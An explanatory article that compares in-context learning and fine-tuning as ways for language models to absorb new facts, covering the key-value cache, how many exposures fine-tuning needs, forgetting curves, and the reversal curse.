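# In-context learning versus fine-tuning for absorbing new knowledge into language models

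## What are the two ways a language model can take in something new?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. After its developers have trained it, it can take in new information in two ways. With in-context learning, the model reads the information in its context window, the stretch of text it works on at any one time. This changes its predictions but not its weights, the numbers inside the network. Fine-tuning is further training on the information, which changes the weights by gradient descent. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, liken in-context learning to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one.

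A model's world-model is the information inside it that determines its predictions about how things are and what follows from them. Comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning bears on whether runtime learning (any learning a model does while running with fixed weights) can improve the world-model more than gradient descent does. If a model draws more correct conclusions from a fact it has just read than from the same fact after training on it, that is some evidence that runtime learning can. The comparison is complicated, however, because gradient descent produced the model's ability to learn from context.

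### Weights and one step of training

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. More precisely, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the words "So long and thanks for" are followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33 and "that" with 0.08. For a given text, these probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs to produce an output. A large model has many billions of weights.

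Training adjusts the weights by guess and correction. The model gives its probabilities for the next token of a real text, and the training program computes a loss from the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

If "all" comes next in the example, the loss is about 0.8 (with natural logarithms). If "that" comes next, it is about 2.5. The program then works out the gradient of the loss, which contains one number for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a short distance in the opposite direction:

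θ_new = θ_old − η∇L

Here θ stands for all the weights, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the length of the step. After the step, the model gives the same text a slightly higher probability. Gradient descent repeats this step many times. Pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, runs gradient descent on trillions of tokens of text in the largest cases, such as the more than 15 trillion used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

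### The context window and its cache

None of this happens while a model is answering questions. New text then affects the prediction through attention, the part of a transformer (the standard design for large language models) that moves information between tokens. A transformer works in layers, and in each layer it multiplies every token's current vector by fixed weight matrices to get three more vectors. Roughly, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains them, the query encodes what information is wanted at that position, the key encodes what information the position offers, and the value is the content itself. The layer compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In symbols:

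Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a key vector.

A token's key and value do not depend on anything that comes after it, so the software can compute them once and store them in the key-value cache. Every new token adds an entry in each layer, and every later step reads all the entries. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the cache size as 0.33 MB per token for Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts a single 128,000-token context at about 42 GB, more than half the memory of an Nvidia H100 processor.

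### One invented fact along both routes

A made-up fact helps show what each route does, because no model could have known it beforehand. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".

They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on sets of 30 such facts with 30 paraphrases of each. At every position in the sentence, the model predicts the next token and the program computes the loss. The loss is high at the title because nothing in pretraining connects it with Barrington. The gradient step then shifts the weights so that the title becomes more likely after "Daphne Barrington is the director of". The model stores the fact as this small change across many weights, which it also uses for other things, and keeps no copy of the sentence.

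The shift outlasts the session and affects every later conversation with that model, but it isn't permanent. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented entities into the continuing pretraining of OLMo, an open model, at 1 and 7 billion parameters, and measured the probability of the facts after each training step. The probability rose sharply soon after the model trained on a passage, then fell as training moved on to other text. In their account, a model acquires a fact by accumulating small gains in probability, each of which it partly loses.

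A user can instead put the same sentence in the context window, followed by a question about Barrington. The model processes the sentence, perhaps fifteen tokens, and the software stores their keys and values in the cache. For Llama-3-70B, these take up about 5 MB, compared with some 140 GB for the weights, which stay unchanged. Queries from the question match keys from the sentence, attention carries the content forward, and the title becomes the likely answer after a single reading. When the session ends, the software discards the cache, and the model retains nothing from the sentence. An operator can save the text and supply it again next time, but it then takes up memory again.

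New information is also removed differently in each case. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, point out that cache entries after a sentence in the context already contain some of its information, so removing every trace of the sentence means recomputing everything after it. The only equally exact way to remove a single fact from the weights is to go back to an earlier copy of the model and train it again without that fact.

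### Variants of each route

Full fine-tuning lets gradient descent change every weight, but it takes much more memory than running the model. Lecture slides from the University of Washington estimate that a model with one billion parameters needs about 18 GB for fine-tuning and about 3 GB for running, because training also requires storing the gradient and two running averages of past gradients. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this extra memory use. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W + BA and gradient descent changes only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices 8 numbers wide, this reduces the number of trained values from 16.8 million to 65,536. LoRA also restricts the possible changes to W, so full fine-tuning might still succeed where LoRA fails.

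The training text can differ too. Continued pretraining is fine-tuning on plain documents with the same next-token objective as pretraining. Other fine-tuning uses questions paired with answers, which also teaches the model how to respond.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), often listed as a third option, is a way of filling the context. A program searches a document store for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context, while the model's weights stay fixed. This adds a new way to fail, because the search may miss the right passage. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that benchmarks with a search step rarely separate a failed search from a failure to learn from what the search found. Their own benchmark, CL-bench, removes the search step by putting everything the model needs in the context.

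### Learning a format and learning a fact

A model can score higher after seeing new text without learning any facts from it. Putting a few worked examples in a prompt, as users often do, helps, but Jurafsky and Martin think the main benefit is showing the model the task and the form of the output. Even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

Chlon and Huang turn this into arithmetic. They measure what a model gains from some data as log₂ of the probability it gives the right answer with the data, divided by the probability it gave without. If the title of Barrington's work goes from a probability of 1/1,024 to 1/2, the gain is 9 bits. On average, they prove, the gain splits like this:

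gain = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair means correcting the model's general expectations, for instance so that it expects the answers to be titles of creative works and not dates. A context with no information about the question can supply only this correction. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one its stored information would allow. The same equation covers in-context learning and fine-tuning, but they can fail at different stages. A transformer's cache retains everything in the text within its window, so in-context learning fails there only when the model doesn't use what is stored. Fine-tuning can also fail earlier, if the information is lost when it is stored in the weights.

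The confusion can arise with fine-tuning too. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a small model had learned facts about invented subjects in pretraining but relied on explicit grammatical cues to recall them. Fine-tuning on some of the subjects was meant to teach it to infer from examples in the context which attribute to supply, and the test used the remaining subjects. The model learned another way to recall facts it already had, without learning any new ones.

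### Four tests of absorption

Even for a genuine fact, "the model has learned it" can mean several things. In order of difficulty:

1. Repeating: the model completes the sentence as it stood, "Daphne Barrington is the director of…".
2. Recognising: it handles the fact in other words, such as "Which work did Barrington direct?".
3. Deriving: it answers what the text implies but does not say. One case is reversal ("Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?"), where models trained only on the forward statement tend to fail, a failure known as the reversal curse. Another is combination: if a second document reports that "A Journey Through Time" won a prize in Lisbon, whose work won it?
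4. Applying: it uses the fact when nothing in the request points to it. Asked to suggest speakers for a conference of directors, it thinks of including Barrington.

Researchers have built versions of most of these. Chang and colleagues wrote 1,800 probes for their invented passages, divided equally among exact repetition, paraphrase, and questions that combine several sentences. Training on a passage raised the probability of the right answer most for repetition, less for paraphrase, and least for combination. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) test deriving in more depth in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They took real facts about animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense, so a model might learn that gruds are abmes (dogs are mammals) and that abmes are rony (warm-blooded), then have to judge whether gruds are rony.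 Their hardest questions are about a category for which the training text gives only the larger category it belongs to.

Applying new knowledge is harder to test. For fine-tuned models, the closest test is out-of-context reasoning, in which the model draws a conclusion from training data that is absent from the prompt, without writing out its reasoning steps. For in-context learning, Dou and colleagues have models decide cases under the laws of a fictional country, though the task directs the models to the text of those laws.

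A model with the sentence in its context can pass the repeating test by copying, as in an open-book exam, so a win for in-context learning on that test is almost meaningless. The comparison starts to be informative when the model has to derive something that follows from the sentence.

### What makes a comparison fair

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the mixed results of earlier studies to inconsistent set-ups. Some studies used different model sizes or numbers of examples for in-context learning and fine-tuning. Others stopped fine-tuning after one pass through the data, which is too little for a fair test. The remedy is a data-matched comparison, which gives both methods the same information and tests them on the same questions.

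The information has to be new, or the test measures what the model already knew. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) uses invented celebrities, with names and descriptions paired at random, to keep out anything from pretraining. A good study also tests the model without the context. When Dou and colleagues did this, the model solved under 1% of their tasks. However, preliminary tests by Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models reason less well in context when nonsense words replace plausible names, so a nonsense dataset may understate what in-context learning can do.

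Matching the data is also complicated. On their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only about one document in eight into the context, because the documents overlapped and longer contexts caused interference. It is unclear which route this favours. The settings cannot be matched directly either, since fine-tuning depends on the learning rate and the number of passes, while in-context learning depends on things like how often the examples are repeated. Ghosh and colleagues therefore compare each route at its best, after up to 50 passes of training and up to 16 repetitions in context. They do not try to equalise compute, which they consider difficult because fine-tuning uses a lot of compute once, during training, while in-context learning uses a lot every time someone asks a question. A study can at least report how much compute each route used.

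Experimenters also need to score both routes the same way. In free generation, the model writes an answer and the experimenter checks it, often by exact match, which is harsh on long answers. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 recalled 96.7% of names but only 50% of descriptions, even when the question followed the order of the training text, and they attribute part of the gap to the scoring. In multiple-choice likelihood scoring, which Lampinen and colleagues use, the experimenter compares the probabilities the model gives to a correct answer and to several wrong ones, without showing it the options. This method is more lenient because a model can rank the correct answer above the wrong ones and still write something else when answering unaided.

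## How many examples does each route need?

A model can often learn a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, from a few dozen examples by either route, and researchers have argued since 2020 about which route makes better use of them. The routes differ much more for facts. A model can usually answer a question about a fact after reading it once in its context, but it usually has to train on the fact many times, preferably in varied wording, to store it in its weights.

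### Tasks, from GPT-3 to many-shot prompting

The argument began with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI put as many worked examples of a task into the prompt as the model's 2,048-token window would hold, typically between 10 and 100. On some benchmarks the 175-billion-parameter model matched or beat models fine-tuned on thousands of examples, but those models were a fraction of its size.

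Liu and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. Their method, T-Few, trains a very small set of added weights on a few dozen examples per task. An 11-billion-parameter model trained this way outscored GPT-3 given examples in its prompt. The number of examples was about equal this time, but the models still differed, since T-Few started from T0, which had already been trained on many other tasks phrased as instructions.

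Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, removed the difference in models. They gave the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the same number of examples along both routes. Their interest was in a common charge against fine-tuning, that it teaches shortcuts. A model that trains on judging whether one sentence follows from another may learn to answer yes whenever the two share many words, and then fail on a dataset built to punish that habit. On such datasets they found that both routes generalized about equally well, with large swings depending on model size and the number of examples. At least part of fine-tuning's poor reputation therefore came from testing it on smaller models. (Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless count this study among those that favour fine-tuning, and in their own rerun on one of its datasets fine-tuning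 did generalize better.)

Longer context windows then raised the number of examples a prompt could hold. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples and saw large gains over a handful. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), Bertsch and colleagues found that fine-tuning needed more data than in-context learning but could sometimes outperform it when given additional data. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that in-context learning has an advantage here because it leaves the weights fixed, which preserves a general command of language that fine-tuning partly destroys.

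The studies reach different conclusions largely because they varied different things. The early ones changed the model along with the route, and most of the difference between routes disappeared when Mosbach and colleagues used the same model for both. The many-shot studies changed the amount of data.

### A language that no model has seen

All of these studies used natural language, and a model may have seen any public benchmark during pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem with artificial languages, each a set of strings generated by a small grammar. The strings have no meaning, so knowledge from pretraining can't supply the answers, and the grammar determines exactly which strings belong to the language. The model has to learn the pattern from example strings alone, without instructions that different models might interpret differently.

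In one of the languages, a rule rewrites a symbol as either 9 8 7 or 8 7, with equal probability. A second rule produces 6 5 or 6 4 5, and a third produces 3 1 or 1 2 3. Higher rules arrange these pieces in particular orders and then combine the arrangements, for a total of four levels. A string can therefore contain 6 5 8 7 3 1 but not 6 5 8 7 3 2, because no combination of rules puts a 2 directly after a 3.

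Loss on new strings alone doesn't show how well a model has learned such a language, because as the model gets more examples, its loss also falls on strings that are slightly wrong. The two routes also give the model different prompts and weights, so a lower loss on one of them need not mean better learning. Ghosh and colleagues therefore check whether the model gives correct strings a lower loss than near misses, which they make by adding, deleting or replacing one token in a correct string. They use a parser to confirm that each near miss breaks the grammar. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct string gets a lower loss than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

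They ran this test on 18 open models from 2022 to 2024, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, and gave them 1 to 1,024 example strings. With enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning, and size made little difference. But the models needed very different amounts of training. The Llama-2 models reached their best result after a median of 7.5 passes, and the Llama-3 models after a median of 37.

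In-context learning varied much more from model to model. To treat all models alike, Ghosh and colleagues limited this ranking to 32 examples, the most that fitted in every model's window. The average scores were:

| Model family | Fine-tuning (1 to 1,024 examples) | In-context learning (up to 32 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Opt | 0.91 | 0.64 |
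| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The two columns cover different numbers of examples, so the table can be used to rank the families within each route but not to compare the routes. With equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning still did better in most models, and its lead grew with more examples. In-context learning came close to fine-tuning in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. Newer or larger models were not always better at in-context learning. Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral-7B beat the 12-billion-parameter Mistral. Repeating examples in the prompt made results worse because the copies took up space that new examples could have used.

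Fine-tuning led only on the language used in training. Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the resulting languages. Fine-tuning and in-context learning scored about the same on these, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

Another test kept the grammar but changed its symbols. Fine-tuning worked almost as well as before, but in-context learning got worse, most of all when the new symbols were tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining. A model that could learn any pattern from its context should have done equally well, since the pattern was the same. In these models, at least, in-context learning depended on how familiar the material was.

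The models in these tests had no instruction training and at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's strongest models. Larger models may well learn more from context. Ghosh and colleagues expect fine-tuning to improve with size too, and so to stay ahead, but its scores in their tests were already close to the maximum, so in-context learning has more room to improve.

### Why the weights need many exposures

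Seeing more strings helps a model learn a grammar, because no single string shows all the rules. But a fact can fit in one sentence, and the model can get all of it from a single reading because pretraining has already taught it to look things up in its context.

Gradient descent can't store a fact in the weights in a single step, because a step large enough to do so would disrupt too much of the model's other knowledge. The number of exposures needed depends on how much the model learns from each one and how much it forgets before the next.

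Chang and colleagues measured how much a model learned from each exposure to new facts and how much it later forgot. They inserted their invented passages into OLMo's pretraining once, ten times in identical wording, or ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 training steps between insertions. The first exposure to a passage raised the probability of its facts more than later exposures did. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. More pretraining did not clearly increase the gain. After 1.5 trillion tokens, the model gained about as much from an exposure as after 170 billion.

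To describe forgetting, they took the share R of the gain that the model still retained t steps after its peak. R fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

The model thus lost as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The constant a gives the speed of forgetting. For the middle checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, tested on exact repetition, a was 0.25 after training on identical copies and 0.21 after training on paraphrases. Identical copies raised the probability more at first, but the model forgot them faster, and the two conditions had reached a similar level by step 2,000. At the last checkpoint, however, on questions that combined several sentences, the model forgot slightly faster after paraphrases (0.19) than after copies (0.16).

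If R eventually reaches zero, the model never builds up knowledge of a fact that appears too rarely, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between appearances that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They estimate that it is dozens of times shorter when each training step uses 128 sequences instead of 2,048. Fine-tuning often uses even smaller batches (Ghosh and colleagues used 8), but it returns to the same text on every pass, which keeps the intervals short. This probably helps explain why repeated passes work, and why the model may forget the facts once training moves on to other text.

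Chang and colleagues tracked probabilities and did not check when the model would start answering correctly, so their experiment doesn't show how many exposures the model needs to learn a fact.

### Varied wording

A model can be trained on a fact often enough to reproduce it and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave, in six sentences, the person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

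When each person had a single biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models could reproduce the text but answered almost none of the questions. Neither a larger model (up to 682 million parameters) nor different fine-tuning settings helped. Accuracy rose sharply when the models had trained on several versions of each biography, with different phrasing or shuffled sentences.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the reason inside the models, using simple classifiers to find where each attribute was stored. After training on a single version, the model had linked a person's employer to all the words before it, including the birth date and the university, so a question containing only the name wasn't enough to retrieve the employer. After training on varied versions, the model had linked the employer almost entirely to the name, presumably because the name was the only reliable cue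 in every version.

Varying the biographies of only some people, whom the paper calls celebrities, also improved answers about people with a single biography. Mixing the questions into training from the start helped too. Models trained on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. The wording and timing of the exposures can therefore matter more than their number. Synthetic augmentation, in which a model writes the variants, also builds on this finding.

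However, variety can also slow learning. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny four-layer transformers on 100 artificial facts, each a pair of tokens, placed in up to nine of ten kinds of surrounding sequence. The more kinds a fact appeared in, the longer the model took to recall it, even in the kinds it had seen. But for some types of sequence, a model that had seen a fact in very few kinds never learned to recall it in a new one, however long it trained. When training time was short, a moderate amount of variety worked best. These models are much simpler than real language models, but the result suggests that varied wording mainly helps a model recall facts in new contexts, rather than reducing the number of exposures it needs.

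### Learning to recall before learning facts

Some early exposures teach a model no individual facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on similar biographies and tested it throughout on wordings it had not seen. The model soon learned what sort of answer to expect, such as a city for a birthplace, and how common each answer was. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the level of a model that knew these frequencies but nothing about any particular person. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

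During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the person's name when predicting the answer. Until it can do that, the error signal spreads over irrelevant words and training makes little progress. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a second model from scratch with attention patterns copied from the first. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, or when training began with a small group of people and added the rest later.

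When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their already trained model on new people, its attention patterns hardly changed, so in one sense it skipped this stage. It still learned the new facts slowly, and in the first few hundred steps it lost much of what it knew about the old people while learning very little about the new ones. They trace this to the feed-forward layers, where new associations corrupt the stored ones. The model also began with confident, wrong predictions about people it had never encountered, which training had to undo first. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) also found that a much larger model was slow to learn unfamiliar facts.

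### Recognition comes before recall

The number of exposures a model needs also depends on how it has to use the fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, each in ten paraphrases. After each training pass, they asked the models to produce a fact ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and to judge proposed answers, some of which were false.

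In every model, recognition developed before recall. For a while, a model could judge proposed answers well above chance but produce almost none of them. The gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, but it never closed in Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion parameters). The training loss fell steadily throughout, so it did not reveal the gap. Fine-tuning will therefore appear to need fewer exposures in a study that tests recognition than in one that tests recall.

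Recognition also lasted longer than recall. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more gradually and settled at a higher level. Recognition settled higher still when the models had trained for up to 12 more passes after first learning the facts, so exposures that seem redundant when training ends can still protect against later forgetting.

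Training the models on a changed answer was not enough to replace the old one. They produced the new answer, but still accepted the old answer when asked to judge it. The new training text contained nothing to indicate that the old answer was out of date.

Much larger models show a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 about basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but when shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. For share prices, which the web covers more densely, recall caught up with recognition at earlier dates, but for lottery numbers it never fully did. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiments because nobody outside the companies knows how often each fact appeared in training.

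### What the number of examples leaves out

In-context learning looks extremely sample-efficient if we count only the document the user pastes in, but the model learned how to use that document during pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained weights, so its count should include pretraining too, though it is less clear how much fine-tuning benefits from it. Chang and colleagues found that longer pretraining did not help OLMo learn more from each exposure. Zucchet and colleagues, however, found that new people became easier to learn about as training went on, in a small model whose training population changed at regular intervals.

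The count also ignores how often the model has to read the examples again, which is why Liu and colleagues called fine-tuning cheaper. A rough calculation shows how the costs compare. By a common rule of thumb, reading a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. For a model with N parameters and a document of D tokens:

cost of reading = 2 × N × D × number of questions

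cost of training = 6 × N × D × number of exposures

The two routes use the same amount of compute when there are three questions for every training exposure to the document. If fine-tuning takes ten passes over ten paraphrases of about the document's length, that makes 100 exposures, so fine-tuning uses less compute after about 300 questions. An operator can raise that number by keeping the document's cache between questions, which takes up memory. Reading in context uses far less compute for a report that a few colleagues will ask about, but fine-tuning would use less for one that comes up in millions of conversations, provided that the model can still recall the report after its next round of training.

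## Does a fact learned by fine-tuning work in reverse?

Repetition and varied wording help a model answer questions about a fact, but they don't remove the reversal curse. Models that fail a reversed question after fine-tuning, such as who directed "A Journey Through Time", answer it almost perfectly when the training sentence about Daphne Barrington is in the prompt. Several training methods reduce the curse or, in some tests, remove it, but nearly all of them work by making the model predict the part of the fact that originally came first.

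### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues divided their invented celebrities into three groups of 30. In the training documents, they put the name first for one group and the description first for another. They wrote the third group's documents in both orders, to help the model learn that such statements work both ways, and tested the model only on the first two groups. The training set had 3,600 documents.

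The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 recalled almost every name when the question followed the training order. When the order was reversed, it scored 0.0% on facts trained with the name first and 0.1% on facts trained with the description first.

A score of zero could still hide partial learning, so the researchers also checked whether a description made the right name more probable than a random name from the training set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of 12 runs across four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. In 11 of the 12 runs, the right name was slightly less probable on average, but this may be chance because all the runs used the same facts.

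Changing the training set-up didn't raise reverse accuracy above the level of guessing either. The researchers varied the learning rate and batch size for the smallest GPT-3 and for Llama-7B (Meta's 2023 model), enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents, and tried prompt tuning, which trains a few added input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Another experiment used instructions instead of biographies. Some models trained on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" and others on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Each dataset had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also showed the question followed by its answer, and the test used the remaining 100. Llama-1 models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters scored above 80% when the question came first in the instruction and below 7% when the answer came first. Berglund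 and colleagues attributed the lower scores to guessing, since an answer from the training set often fits the question by chance.

They also tested real knowledge without any fine-tuning. GPT-4 could name a parent 79% of the time when asked about 1,000 popular celebrities, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it for the child of each parent, with ten attempts per question, and it named the celebrity for only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

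The GPT-4 test on parents and children is weaker evidence, as "The Reversal Curse" acknowledges, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. GPT-4 might also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, although Llama-1 models without that kind of training showed a similar gap between the two directions. The test includes only pairs in which GPT-4 had already named the parent, which favours the forward direction, from child to parent.

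Grosse and colleagues (2023) found the same asymmetry in pretraining. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a training document affects an output. In models of up to 52 billion parameters, documents that gave the two items in the same order as the test had far more influence than documents that reversed them. This also held for translation from English to Mandarin. The method relies on several approximations, but it doesn't require fine-tuning or invented celebrities.

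### A toy model of one gradient step

A very simple model shows why gradient descent might have this effect. Suppose a model stores all its facts in one weight matrix W. Every item has a vector u, which represents it in the prompt, and a vector v, which represents it as a possible answer. All the vectors have length 1. The score of b as the continuation of a is

score(b | a) = u_aᵀ W v_b

and a softmax turns the scores of all the candidates into probabilities. A gradient step on "a, then b" changes the weights to roughly

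W_new = W + c · u_a v_bᵀ

where c is the learning rate multiplied by 1 − p(b | a). (The step also lowers the scores of wrong answers to a, but this has little effect on the reverse question.) Placing the added term between the relevant vectors gives the change in each score:

change in score(b | a) = c (u_a · u_a)(v_b · v_b) = c

change in score(a | b) = c (u_b · u_a)(v_b · v_a)

The forward score rises by c, because the dot product of a unit vector with itself is 1. The reverse score changes only to the extent that the vectors for a and b are already similar.

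Suppose each vector has 4,096 entries and a and b are unrelated. The dot product of two random unit vectors of that dimension is typically about 1/64 in size, so the product of two such dot products is about 1/4,096. If training continues until c adds up to 10, the forward score rises by 10 and the reverse score moves by about 0.002, up or down. If 30 candidates are equally likely at the start, the probability of the right answer rises from 3.3% to 99.9% in the forward direction and stays at 3.3% in reverse.

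Similar vectors wouldn't necessarily help. The same step changes the reverse score of any other name x by c (u_b · u_a)(v_b · v_x), so if the film's title is equally similar to every director's name, all their scores rise by the same amount and the right name gains no advantage. Training the vectors as well as W adds little, because the forward score depends on u_a and v_b while the reverse score depends on u_b and v_a.

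Unlike the toy model, real models have many layers and handle names of several tokens and words that change with the direction ("directed" and "was directed by"). They may also use the same vectors for input and output, which would connect the two scores. Pretraining could also have taught them a general way to store a fact so that it can be recalled from either end. The algebra therefore shows only that next-token training doesn't require the reverse link; it can't prove that a large model will fail. Berglund and colleagues make the same point when they call the gradient update "myopic", because it depends on predicting B from A now, not on having to predict A from B later.

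### Proofs for one-layer transformers

Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer whose combined weights start at zero. According to the summary in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the probability of B given A approaches one, while the probability of A given B never exceeds that of a random guess. Training strengthens the weight from A to B without changing the weight from B to A.

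In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) find the same failure in a slightly different one-layer model, and also a way to avoid it. Their model multiplies two trained matrices together. Under their assumptions, gradient descent on such a product tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. This norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is low when the rows repeat one another.

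A simplified example is a two-by-two table whose rows are the prompts Alice and Bob and whose columns are the answers Alice and Bob. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a 1 in Alice's row under Bob. The table with the smallest nuclear norm then has zeros everywhere else, including the reverse cell, in Bob's row under Alice. If training also requires a 1 for Alice to Alice and a 1 for Bob to Bob, the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, when the reverse cell contains 0, and 2 when it contains 1. So gradient descent fills in the reverse link, although no example required it.

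Ma and colleagues call these extra statements an identity bridge. They tested them on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with 100 randomly paired husbands and wives. Reverse accuracy rose from about zero to about 50%. To get this gain, they had to repeat each forward fact six times and write the identity statement as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", because the obvious version, "The name of Alice is Alice", had no effect.

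Even then, the model tended to take a shortcut and answer that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers but only 10% for three-token names. The proof shows that next-token training can produce a reverse link under certain conditions, which real names don't meet very well. The sentence that worked also comes close to stating the reverse fact, since it trains the model to produce "Alice" after a description of Bob.

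### Multiple choice and the order of the facts

Models sometimes do better when they can see the possible answers. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* reports tests of six chat models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on the invented celebrities. The models answered open questions, scored by word overlap with the right answer, and multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. The ranges across the six models were:

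| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

Models trained with the name before the description could almost never produce the name from the description, but they could usually pick it from a list. Models trained with the description first could produce the name unaided, but did no better than chance when picking it from four options. Llama models with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

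The paper attributes both results to the models' tendency to start from names. When the researchers told the fine-tuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name at least 70% of the time. Starting from a name works if training linked each name to a description, but it recalls nothing useful if training linked only the description to the name. For example, one model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names to choose from, it wrongly recalled that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him.

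The tendency was hard to remove through training. Extending training from 3 to 20 passes left the multiple-choice scores near chance. Adding practice questions about another group of celebrities helped only on questions about that group.

The models' success on multiple choice doesn't require a reverse link. The list supplies the names, so the model can go forward from each one to its description and see which matches. The toy model could pass this test too. The paper takes the success as evidence that the models understand that A and B are the same person, and that the curse is a problem of recalling backwards, which is possible but not needed to explain the result. The success does show that the stored fact can help answer a reversed question if something else supplies the candidates, whether a list, a search step or the model's own reasoning before it answers.

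### Whether people have the same trouble

People also recall sequences better in the order they learned them. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and psychologists have found that some changes to study material affect backward recall without affecting forward recall. Berglund and colleagues discuss this research and evidence that other primates, after learning to associate two things in one temporal order, often fail to associate them in the reverse order.

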